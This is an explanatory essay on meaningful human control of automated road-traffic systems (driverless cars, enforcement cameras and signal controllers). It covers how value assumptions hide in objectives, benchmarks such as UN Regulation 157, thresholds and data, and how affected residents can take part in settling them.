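# Meaningful Human Control of AI in Road Safety: Making Value Choices Explicit, Contestable and Revisable

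## Automated traffic decisions and what testing leaves open

Meaningful human control is the principle that an automated system's behavior should follow the relevant human reasons, and that someone can rightly be held responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Philosophers and engineers have since applied it to road traffic, where software now drives cars, picks out drivers for fines and times traffic signals.

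More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, and the main argument for automated driving is that it could prevent many of those deaths. Engineers can test whether a system meets its specification, but testing cannot settle whether that specification strikes an acceptable balance between speed, safety, fairness and blame.

### Three kinds of decision

An automated traffic decision is a choice affecting road users that software makes or largely prepares. For example, when a driverless car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street, its software has to choose whether to overtake or hang back, how much room to leave, and how long to keep the queue behind it waiting. It makes such choices continually, without a person approving each one.

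Traffic-offence cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software flags the images that seem to show an offence, such as a driver holding a phone. In many schemes, a human reviewer checks each flagged image before a penalty goes out. If the operator sets a low threshold for flagging images, the system catches more offenders but also sends the reviewer more images of innocent drivers.

A signal controller allocates green time at a junction. Sensors detect approaching traffic, and the software lengthens or shortens each phase to serve a goal, commonly minimising total delay. These decisions draw the least attention because nobody is accused of anything and, on an ordinary day, nobody gets hurt. But if the sensors count cars and miss people on foot, pedestrians wait a little longer at every cycle, without any single incident to complain about.

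Driverless cars have become commonplace in some American cities. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). That month it also began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Its fleet has roughly 4,000 cars, according to unnamed sources cited by the news site Semafor (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Many companies are still testing. Vehicles with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year to November 2025 (California Department of Motor Vehicles, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders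 in California*, 2026).

These counts cover only cars. Enforcement cameras and signal controllers have been common on streets for decades, but their use is harder to count because they belong to many separate police forces and road authorities.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and the most important division is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, called partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must supervise throughout. From level 3 up, the hardware and software perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions, and count as an automated driving system. A level 3 car may still require the person in the driver's seat to take over. A level 4 car doesn't need that person within its stated conditions, so a robotaxi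 can run with nobody in front. A level 5 car would drive wherever a competent human could.

The stated conditions, known as the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances the makers designed the system for. Every claim about a car's safety is relative to this domain. A hundred million miles in the Nevada desert would be little evidence that the same car is safe in London. A company can make its safety claim easier to support by narrowing the domain, for instance by keeping its cars out of a district with chaotic junctions. The people who live there then go without the service, so setting the boundary is partly a technical matter and partly a decision about whom to serve.

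### What technical validation establishes

Technical validation is the testing and analysis that show whether a system meets its stated requirements. Suppose one requirement is that a car travelling at 50 km/h in rain must stop before reaching a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead. Engineers can simulate this thousands of times, varying the pedestrian's pace and clothing, then repeat it on a test track with a dummy, and then watch how the car behaves around real people in traffic.

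In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental organisation with 69 member countries, recommends combining simulation, controlled tests and tests in real traffic. It recommends using all three to test the car's overall behaviour and each of the software's tasks: locating the car, interpreting the scene, planning a path, controlling the vehicle and interacting with its user. ITF acknowledges that rare situations yield little data and that a manufacturer that knows the test scenarios can tune its cars to pass them. It therefore advises authorities to keep updating the scenarios and to randomise them.

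The developer usually gathers the results into a safety case, a document meant to persuade an authority that the system is acceptably safe. Some safety engineers distrust how companies write these documents, because the writer starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and collects support for it. These engineers would rather start by assuming that the car will kill someone and then look for ways that could happen.

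Testing is useful because a car that fails its requirements is dangerous whatever values shaped them, and a surprising result sometimes reveals a missing requirement. Tests can measure a risk, but someone still has to decide how much of it is acceptable, and to whom.

### Safe enough for whom

Developers have often tried to show that self-driving cars are safe by counting the miles they drive. Suppose deaths occur at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is then $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $r$, that chance must be no more than 0.05, so $n$ must be at least about $3/r$. With an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND published that figure in 2016 and concluded that test driving alone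 could not prove that the cars were safe.

That obstacle has shrunk now that Waymo's cars have driven more than 300 million autonomous miles, as Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*. The total alone does not meet RAND's test, which requires that nobody died on any of those miles and that the system stayed the same throughout. Still, a fleet of this size can produce real evidence about average crash rates.

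Some test miles are more informative than others, though. Engineers learn very little from a long straight road between two intersections, and even Google's first target for its self-driving project, in 2009, included ten difficult routes as well as 100,000 ordinary miles. Engineers from other safety-critical industries therefore judge safety by a car's design. They see the car as a heavy robot in an uncontrolled world, so they want a backup for each part that might fail and an explanation of why the software acts as it does. Some machine-learning specialists answer that nobody can fully explain a large operating system either, and that people accept vaccines on statistical grounds. Good evidence probably needs to cover both performance and design. But both camps are arguing about whether a car meets a standard, and neither mileage nor design documents can determine what that standard should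 be.

Members of the public tend to raise that further issue quickly. In 2018 and 2019 the UK Department for Transport and the Sciencewise programme commissioned a dialogue in which 150 people in five places met over three weekends, with experts on hand. Many were hopeful about self-driving cars, particularly about what they might do for disabled people, but their support depended on more than proof of safety. They also wanted widely available benefits, clear accountability and new regulatory bodies. One woman asked how she could be sure of her safety late at night in a shared car with no driver, a risk that crash statistics don't cover. How safe the cars need to be depends on what they are for, who benefits and who bears the risk.

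A made-up example shows how an average can hide that choice. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 60 in cars and 40 on foot, and automated cars would kill 70, with 20 in cars and 50 on foot. Total deaths fall by 30%, so the cars achieve what regulators call a positive risk balance, meaning that the computer driver is no less safe than the human one. But pedestrian deaths rise by a quarter. Good testing could establish all these numbers without showing whether people on foot should bear more risk so that people in cars can bear less. ITF warns more generally against relying on simple comparisons with human drivers. It wants regulators to compare like with like, look at how risk shifts between groups, and hold a public dialogue on what level of risk is acceptable.

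Value choices can also be built into safety measures. Since 2014, California has required companies to report disengagements, which occur when a safety driver takes over from a test vehicle because of a technical failure or other concern. The California DMV says these reports are not meant for comparing companies, and in February 2026 it proposed replacing them with other measures. One would count hard braking, but only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. If a car braked hard for a child on a 25 mph residential street, the incident would not be counted. There may be good reasons for the cut-off, but someone had to choose it, and a company could report the measure accurately for years without anyone asking the people on that street about that choice.

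### From weapons to roads

The demand for meaningful human control began as a reply to the British government, which told parliament in 2013 that weapons systems would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the campaign group Article 36 contrasted this assurance with British military doctrine, which described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors. The group argued that control had to be meaningful and had to cover each individual attack, so setting the parameters of a mission was not enough. Operators needed adequate information about the target and its surroundings, had to start the attack by a positive action, and had to be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer indicates it.

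By 2014 "meaningful human control" was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, though it still has no agreed definition, as Liu and Xu (2025) point out in *Human-controllable AI*. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traced some of the confusion to people using the phrase without its original reference to individual attacks. This left it unclear whether humans were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

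Article 36's version does not transfer to a driverless car, because nobody can take a positive action for every small turn of the wheel. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a version that can. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons, and a brainwashed person's way of deciding may not be their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the machine as part of how people decide and act, and derived two conditions from the theory, tracking and tracing. They took driving as their first civilian case because traffic accidents, like military operations, threaten life and limb.

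### Tracking and tracing

Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have changed if those reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error but turned out to be detecting snow in the background. The traffic equivalent might be a car that slows down outside a school only because its map gives a lower speed for that street. In every test outside the school, it will look as careful as a car that slows because there are children about. But when the school holds its sports day in the park, it will drive past at full speed, while the other car will slow down. Building a car that responds to the children is a separate engineering problem.

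Tracing is the condition that an outcome can be linked to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. For example, a driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we still hold them responsible because their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. With an automated system, responsibility may trace back to a designer, a manager or an operator instead.

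Now suppose a camera flags a driver for holding a phone, the fine goes out, and the object turns out to be a wallet. If the official who approved the threshold knew roughly how many such mistakes it would cause, and knew that wrongly fined drivers could justly blame them for it, tracing holds. It fails if the software's developers know its error rate but assume that the reviewers will catch the mistakes, while the reviewers believe that the software hardly makes any. Each group then has half of what the condition requires. The result is a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. (Researchers have since devised ways to score how well an arrangement meets the condition.)

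Meeting both conditions does not make a system good, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. A city engineer might set the signals to favour commuters' cars, knowing that pedestrians will wait longer and ready to take the blame. The controller then follows a human reason, and a human answers for it. One could object that the controller fails at tracking because the pedestrians' reasons were relevant too, but this depends on whose reasons ought to count, which the theory deliberately leaves open. People have to settle that question before anyone can check whether a system complies.

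### A hand on the wheel and a stop button

Having a person at the wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for control in this sense. In 2016 a driver was sitting at the controls of his self-steering car when it mistook a large white truck for part of the sky, and he died in the crash. Being present does little good if a person lacks the information or the capacity to respond in time, or misunderstands what the machine can do. By contrast, a robotaxi with nobody aboard could be under meaningful human control if it responds to the right reasons and somebody in the company understands it well enough to answer for it.

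A stop button lets someone halt one system at one moment. This is often useful, but the person has to know when to press it, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points to the difficulty of supervising systems that run at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Stopping a car can also create new problems, since it may block an ambulance. The California DMV proposes that companies must report immobilised driverless vehicles. Stopping the camera prevents further fines but doesn't cancel those already issued or change the threshold that produced them. Switching off a signal controller turns off the lights at the junction but doesn't give pedestrians a longer green.

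## Finding the value assumptions in a traffic system

Pedestrians who wait too long at a junction can rarely identify who decided that they should. The wait can result from choices as small as a formula or a camera purchase. Such choices are value assumptions, meaning judgements about what matters, or how much different people's interests count, that are built into a system's goals, thresholds, data or benchmarks. Brouwers, Varga and D'Hauwers (2026) interviewed Belgian authorities, companies and civil society groups about new traffic technology. They warn that efficiency or commercial aims may dominate by default when these choices stay implicit.

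### A procedure for listing them

The procedure is to examine a system in five places. Most of the evidence is in documents the operator or supplier should already have: the purchasing specification, the configuration settings, the test protocol and, for software that learns, the reward formula used in training.

1. Find the objective, which is whatever quantity the software tries to make as large or as small as possible.
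2. Find the benchmark, meaning the driver, system or past performance that this system has to match or beat.
3. List the thresholds at which its behaviour changes, such as how confident a camera must be before it flags a driver.
4. Look at the data: what the sensors record, and whose behaviour the software learned from.
5. Look for omissions. Stand in the street, write down everyone who uses it, and cross out those who appear in the first four places. Whoever remains has been left out.

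The record for each item should include the choice made, who made it, who gains and who bears the risk. It is acceptable to record that nobody knows who made the choice, but that is a cause for concern.

A useful test of whether a setting belongs on the list is to swap in an alternative that a reasonable engineer might have picked. If the swap would leave some road users better off and others worse off, the setting is a value assumption. If it would only make the software run faster, the engineers can choose the setting themselves.

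### Counting cars or counting people

Suppose a signal controller has to choose which of two movements gets the next green. Twenty cars carrying 26 people wait on one road. A bus carrying 40 people waits on the other, and 15 pedestrians are waiting to cross alongside it. A controller that counts vehicles favours the cars by 20 to 1, while one that counts people favours the bus and pedestrians by 55 to 26.

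Counting people still leaves open whom to count and how much weight to give each person. If the controller counts only people inside vehicles, the bus wins by 40 to 26, and the pedestrians benefit by luck. When there is no bus, the controller gives them no priority, however many are waiting. If everyone counts equally and there is no bus, the cars win by 26 to 15. The pedestrians would go first only if the city counted each of them as more than 1.7 car occupants. It might have reasons to do so, since they are standing in the rain and may lose patience and cross on red, but a sensor cannot measure how much extra weight they should get.

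Researchers have mostly counted vehicles. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 studies of controllers that learn by trial and error to coordinate several junctions. Only two of the 44 included pedestrians in the reward, the score that the software learns to maximise. The reward in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) is a typical example for a single junction:

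$$r^t = -\sum_{v \in V} \frac{d_v^t}{d_{max}}$$

Here $d_v^t$ is the delay to vehicle $v$ at time $t$, and $d_{max}$ is the longest delay expected at that junction. The software scores highest when vehicle delay is smallest. A full bus counts the same as a car with only a driver, and pedestrians aren't counted.

A system's label does not reliably show what the system counts. *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) describes a reward that counts every traveller in a car, bus or tram equally. But the reward is summed over vehicles, so it leaves out pedestrians.

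Zhang and colleagues' own controller does count them. They trained it on a simulation of three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne, with this reward:

$$r_t = -\left(w_{veh}\sum_i N_{i,t}^{veh} + w_{ped}\sum_j N_{j,t}^{ped}\right)$$

The first sum is the number of people in delayed vehicles, and the second is the number of pedestrians waiting at the crossings. Both weights are set to 1. It is a considerate design, which makes it a good trial for the procedure:

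| Where to look | Choice made | Who made it | Who gains | Who bears the cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Minimise the number of delayed people, each counting once | The researchers | Bus passengers, people on foot | People in nearly empty cars |
| Benchmark | Beat nine other controllers on total delay to individuals | The researchers | Larger groups | Small groups whose longer waits disappear in the total |
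| Threshold | A vehicle counts as delayed below 5 km/h | The researchers | People in stationary traffic | People in traffic crawling at 6 km/h |
| Threshold | A green phase lasts at least 10 seconds | The researchers | Whoever is waiting for the next phase | People who cross slowly |
| Data | Occupants of each vehicle, people waiting at each crossing | The researchers; on a real street, whoever buys the sensors | Groups that sensors count well | Anyone the sensors miss |
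| Omission | No term for cyclists | The researchers | Everyone else at the junction | Cyclists |

The last row is easy to overlook because Zhang and colleagues name cyclists among the people a fair system should serve, even though the sum leaves cyclists out.

The shape of a formula matters as well as its terms. *DeCoR* (2026) trained a signal controller in simulation with several versions of a reward that included both pedestrians and vehicles. Compared with the basic version, penalties that increased linearly cut total waiting by 50.3% for vehicles and 5.9% for pedestrians. Penalties that increased exponentially, to suppress extreme delays, cut it by 54.6% and 15.1%. The longest pedestrian wait fell by 1.0% in the linear version and 17.8% in the exponential one. Either version would pass a test limited to whether both groups were better off than before, but the choice between them mattered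 far more to pedestrians than to drivers.

Better signal control can shorten waits for both pedestrians and drivers. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained one controller to run eight signals for both groups, using real demand data with up to 6,000 pedestrians and 558 vehicles an hour. In simulation, average waits fell by up to 52% per vehicle and 67% per pedestrian compared with fixed-time signals. But fixed-time signals leave a lot of avoidable waiting. Once a controller has removed it, giving one group more green time more often means taking it from another.

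### What happened on real streets

Pittsburgh installed an adaptive system called Surtrac at nine junctions in 2012. Travel times fell by 26% and idling at red lights by 40%, according to Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*. But people walking and cycling noticed that they were waiting longer at corners. The system relied mainly on cameras trained on vehicles. Mobility Lab also describes pedestrians who reported being stranded at signals optimised for cars, and credits local community partners with getting a quick response. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes a later upgrade that was meant to lengthen crossing times significantly.

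The Pittsburgh benchmark had the same bias as the cameras. The US Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* (2018) reported a 40% reduction in vehicle waiting time and a 20% reduction in emissions, but gave no figure for pedestrian waiting time. The evidence that pedestrians were worse off therefore comes from their complaints rather than from measurement.

Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to suggest new signal timings, which a city's engineers can accept or reject. Google Research's *Green Light* reports that the service operates in more than 100 cities and measures its impact by the stops it saves drivers. Early numbers suggest up to 30% fewer. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* found that the number of stops was the only variable the system optimised, and that Google had picked test junctions without complications such as bus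 lanes, bike lanes and busy pedestrian crossings. Engineers in Manchester often ignored the suggestions because they had deliberately set certain lights to help buses or to discourage drivers from cutting through residential streets. The resulting stops looked wasteful in the data but served these policies. The engineers could protect the timings because they knew the reasons for them, but a city that had lost that knowledge might well have accepted the changes.

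Better sensors alone don't ensure that a traffic system's success is measured for everyone it detects. A controller installed in San Anselmo, California, in August 2025 tracks bicycles and pedestrians as well as cars and buses, but its published measure of success leaves out pedestrians. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports a reduction of about 30% in time spent in traffic, which saved drivers a combined 91 hours.

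At Manly, in Sydney, the transport authority started with the needs of pedestrians. Thermal cameras count the crowds coming off ferries and buses, and the signals respond with longer or more frequent walk phases. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports that 34% fewer people stepped out on the flashing red man. That figure comes from a government press release about a single crossing, and it measures risky behaviour rather than injuries. The release also gives no figure for the delay to drivers, the reverse of San Anselmo's omission. Still, the trial used SCATS, the adaptive platform that already ran the city's lights, so technical limits do not explain why signals elsewhere favour cars.

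Data can also leave people out before anyone sets a traffic signal. The International Transport Forum's *Artificial Intelligence in Proactive Road Infrastructure Safety Management* (2021), which covers software that predicts where crashes will happen, warns that relying heavily on data from motor vehicles can lead analysts to neglect dangers to people walking and cycling. Collecting data from phones and wearable devices would help, but only the more tech-savvy use them, so this remedy needs its own entry on the list. In *Lessons learned and policy recommendations*, from a European project on AI for automated driving, Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues (2025) report that classes with too few examples in the training data, including cyclists, were a consistent source of detection errors. Balancing the data did more to fix this than refining the software's design.

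### The careful driver of UN Regulation 157

For cars, the most consequential assumption is often the benchmark. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while the person in the driver's seat does something else. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. A car can't avoid every crash, so the regulation uses a "competent and careful" human driver as the benchmark. The system must prevent any crash that such a driver could have prevented in the same situation.

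UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, sets numerical values for how this driver reacts. When another car cuts in, the driver isn't expected to notice until that car has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², over the next 0.6 seconds.

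These figures are enough to work out a stopping distance. Let $v$ be the speed, $t$ the time before braking starts, $T$ the time the brakes take to reach full force and $a$ the full deceleration. If the braking builds up evenly, then:

$$d = vt + \left(vT - \frac{aT^2}{6}\right) + \frac{(v - aT/2)^2}{2a}$$

The first term is the distance the car travels before the driver brakes, the second is the distance while the braking builds up, and the third is the distance at full braking. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), these are 19.2, 9.5 and 13.6 metres, so the car stops after about 42 metres.

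A more alert driver, who perceives the risk in 0.2 seconds and starts braking 0.5 seconds later, stops after 35 metres, which is 7.5 metres shorter than the regulation's driver needs. At the point where the alert driver stops, the regulation's driver is still travelling at 38 km/h. At 130 km/h, the same 0.45-second difference in reaction time would add 16 metres to the stopping distance.

The regulation contains a second model, which anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the danger. It reacts in 0.75 seconds but never brakes harder than 6 m/s².

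| Driver, at 60 km/h | Time before braking | Full deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model in the regulation | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s² | 42.3 m |
| Second model, braking fully throughout | 0.75 s | 6.0 m/s² | 39.5 m |
| A more alert driver (invented for comparison) | 0.70 s | 7.6 m/s² | 34.8 m |

A model driver with slower reactions makes the standard easier to meet. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models are used to separate preventable situations from the rest. Each tenth of a second added to the driver's reaction time moves some crashes out of the preventable group. The manufacturer benefits because its car no longer has to avoid those crashes, while the people in the other vehicle bear the risk. UNECE accepts that an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that the model driver could not,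 but this guidance doesn't require the system to do so.

One way to check the numbers is to compare the models with real drivers. In 2025, *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both models on 38 near-crashes, recorded in ordinary traffic, in which another vehicle had cut in. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had not. Near-crashes make human drivers look better than they are, because the sample leaves out those who reacted too late and crashed. But the careful driver in a benchmark is presumably meant to resemble the people who avoided crashing.

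National governments adopted the regulation, and industry took part in the argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists among its July 2021 documents "Concerns with proposed ALKS performance model", a paper from CLEPA and OICA, the trade associations of parts suppliers and carmakers. The associations were entitled to object, and they may have been right about what brakes can do. But an entry on the list of value assumptions should name them, because reaction times that look like findings about human beings were also negotiated.

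### Safer than which human?

Companies and politicians more often promise a car that is safer than the average human driver. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose that such people drive a tenth of a city's miles and crash 10 times per million miles, while everybody else crashes twice. The average is then 2.8 crashes per million miles. An automated car that crashes 2.4 times is 14% safer than the average driver and 20% more dangerous than a sober, attentive one. If it replaces the drunk drivers' trips, crashes will fall. If it mostly replaces careful taxi drivers, they will rise. (Britain has avoided this problem by choosing the careful and competent driver as its legal standard.)

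The comparison also depends on which roads are included, since motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. It depends on which injuries are counted, because a car might have fewer minor collisions but the same number of deadly ones. It can also hide who is hurt, as in the invented city where deaths fell overall but rose among pedestrians. Regulation 157 could allow this shift in risk because it defines an unreasonable risk as an increase in the overall risk to the driver, the occupants and other road users.

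The published results for robotaxis are good enough that many of these choices don't change the conclusion. In the 2025 paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo counted the company's crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, regardless of who caused them. They based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways, and adjusted it for where in each city the robotaxis drove and for unreported injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than the human benchmark. They also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists alike, and 96% fewer involving collisions between vehicles at intersections.

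These results don't support the worry that a good average might hide a growing danger to pedestrians, who benefited more than cyclists did. The rates are per mile driven, and robotaxis could add traffic, but they would have to drive more than twelve times the miles they replaced before they injured more pedestrians than human drivers had. Waymo's own tally in June 2025, at 96 million miles, gave similar results, with 91% fewer crashes causing serious injuries and 80% fewer causing any injury. The fleet has since driven more than three times as far.

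The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer or more deaths than human drivers. At the national death rate, human drivers would be expected to kill about 0.6 people over 56.7 million miles. The results also come from Waymo's employees and cover only Waymo's cars on surface streets in four warm cities. They are strong evidence about that service, but weak evidence about how another company's cars would perform in snow.

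Luigi Di Lillo of the insurer Swiss Re and colleagues, several of them from Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles with those against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against a tougher benchmark that included only people driving recent models, which have features such as automatic emergency braking. But liability claims reflect blame as well as harm. A crash that was plainly the other driver's fault may never lead to a claim against Waymo, whereas Kusano and colleagues would have counted it. Choosing between the two measures means deciding whether to judge the car by every crash it is in or only by those it causes.

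Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding reported less reassuring figures in 2024, after matching about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated or assisted driving against some 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. Automated driving systems had lower odds of a crash than human drivers in most situations, but the odds were 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times higher in turns. The data ended in 2022, covered several companies' test fleets and included only crashes, with no count of the miles driven safely. The study is therefore better evidence of when these cars crashed than of how often. It is still a reason to ask operators for results by situation, because a single average may hide a higher risk at certain times of day.

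### Writing the trade-off into the planner

All these benchmarks measure a car's outward behavior. The car's software includes a trajectory planner, which generates many possible paths several times a second, gives each one a penalty score and follows the path with the lowest. The score usually covers things like discomfort and lost time. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich added the distribution of risk to the score.

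For each person $i$ whom a path might endanger, the planner estimates the probability of a collision, $p_i$, and the harm it would do, $H_i$. The risk to that person is $R_i = p_i H_i$. In simplified notation, the cost of a path with $n$ people at risk is:

$$J = w_B \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i + w_E \cdot D + w_M \cdot \max_i H_i$$

The first term is the average risk. In the second, $D$ is the average gap between one person's risk and another's, so it penalises unequal treatment. The third is the worst harm that anyone might suffer, which gives priority to the person who would be harmed most. The weights $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ determine how much each principle counts. The planner also takes account of who is responsible for a danger, and tries to keep each person's risk within a maximum acceptable level.

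In a hypothetical case, a car is about to overtake a cyclist while a truck approaches in the other lane. Passing close to the cyclist gives the car's passenger a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 5, in some small unit. Passing wide, nearer the truck, changes these to 4 and 3. The average risk is 3 for the close pass and 3.5 for the wide one, so a planner that minimises only the average will choose the close pass. The gap between the two people's risks is 4 for the close pass and 1 for the wide one. With $w_B$ at 1 and the third term switched off, the planner chooses the wide pass once $w_E$, a number in a settings file, exceeds one sixth.

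More equality isn't always better, however. Suppose the only alternative to the close pass exposes both people to a risk of 5. The cyclist is no safer and the passenger is in greater danger, but the gap between their risks disappears. The planner selects this alternative once $w_E$ is above one half. This illustrates the levelling-down objection that a rule that values equality for its own sake can favour making someone worse off for nobody's benefit. The term for average risk counts against such choices, but whether it prevents them depends on the weights.

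Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with other versions, including a selfish one that minimised only the risk to the car's own occupants. The ethical version put less risk on people outside the car than the selfish one did. The test was only a simulation, however, and the planner depended on predictions of where everyone would go, which are least reliable in the confusing situations where the weights matter most. The university announced plans to try the software on a research vehicle. Later in 2023, Geisslinger and other colleagues proposed setting the maximum acceptable risk by weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they license a medicine.

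Geisslinger and colleagues' lasting contribution is probably that they made their code public, so others can read the weights. They didn't prove that these weights were right, and no simulation could, but a cyclists' group that wanted a higher $w_E$ would know exactly what to ask for.

### Assumptions without a setting

Many developers have since moved to planners that learn from examples of driving, which have no such weight to inspect. A network trained on recordings of human drivers learns how closely they pass cyclists, though nobody chose a distance. Some assumptions are thus too diffuse to write down, which is a serious objection to any listing procedure. Wijbenga and colleagues point out that the examples for such a system represent "desired" driving, and that different groups desire different things. Other assumptions are broader still. A signal controller is designed as if a street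 were only a place to get through, so it cannot serve the interests of two neighbours talking on the corner, who experience no delay.

When nobody can say what the system was told to do, a partial solution is to list what it does. Testers can simulate a cyclist in front of the car, measure the gap the car leaves, and then change one thing at a time, such as replacing an adult with a child or a racing bike with a cargo bike. The measured distances go on the list, with "nobody" recorded as the person who made the choice. This method finds only the differences that someone thinks to test. Developers can also put explicit limits around a learned planner. Wijbenga and colleagues added a conventional program after their learned planner to check its paths for collisions and departures from the drivable area. A passing distance could be made explicit in the same way.

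Unwritten assumptions are more likely to come out in conversation. By asking people about trade-offs, Brouwers and colleagues found that several interviewees assumed sustainability would follow once safety and spatial order had been dealt with. That belief could shape a whole programme, though no specification would have contained it.

The objection is still right that no list will be complete. The biggest assumption may be that the junction needed software at all, which an inventory of the software's settings would miss. A long list also tempts officials to reduce it to a score, which hides the value choices again in the weights. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (Rafe and Das, 2026) combined several measures of risk into tiers of readiness for approval for tools such as chatbots that give travel advice. Varying the weights changed 75% of the tier assignments. A score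 this sensitive to its weights mostly reflects the preferences of whoever set them, so the entries are better left separate. If an authority insists on a score, its weights should be listed too.

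## Settling the value choices with the people affected

A list of value assumptions records what someone chose and who gains or loses by it, but somebody still has to decide whether to keep each choice. The theory of meaningful human control can't settle this because it doesn't specify whose reasons should count. An authority can decide alone or involve the people affected. In co-design, those people help specify the system or its rules, rather than only giving their opinion of a finished one.

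### Informing, consulting and sharing power

Suppose a city is about to replace the signal controller at a junction. It informs residents if it posts a notice that pedestrians will wait up to 90 seconds. It consults them if it asks what they think of a 90-second limit, reads the answers and then makes the decision itself. It shares power if residents and engineers set the limit together, or if the city promises in advance to adopt any limit the residents choose between 40 and 90 seconds.

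In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, arranged ways of involving the public in decisions on a ladder with eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, manage people instead of listening to them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people may get a hearing but can't make anyone act on what they say. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

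The ladder implies that higher rungs are better, which is doubtful. Choosing a cable supplier doesn't require a citizens' panel, and residents with full control of one junction might send its traffic past a school in the next district. Consultation is respectable if the authority calls it consultation, but it becomes a problem when people believe they are deciding and later find out that they were advising. Official exercises can easily blur this distinction. The aims of the Department for Transport's *Great self driving exploration*, an earlier British project, included learning how to communicate safety information effectively and finding out what role citizens saw for self-driving vehicles. The first aim helps the department inform the public and the second is a form of consultation, but neither gives the public a decision to make.

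### What to decide before the first meeting

People who never use a system should take part if it puts them at risk. Random selection guards against hearing only from enthusiasts, but it can miss small groups. If wheelchair users made up 1% of a city, a random sample of 84 residents would include none of them 43% of the time, since $0.99^{84} \approx 0.43$. Organisers therefore have to recruit some people deliberately, and pay for their time and travel.

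The best time to start consulting residents is before the authority writes the purchasing specification. Once it has signed a contract, changing the objective costs money, and residents may only be able to influence details such as the wording of the signs. But people find it hard to judge a system that doesn't exist yet, so the authority could meet them twice, first to discuss goals and again to look at simulated results before anyone switches the controller on.

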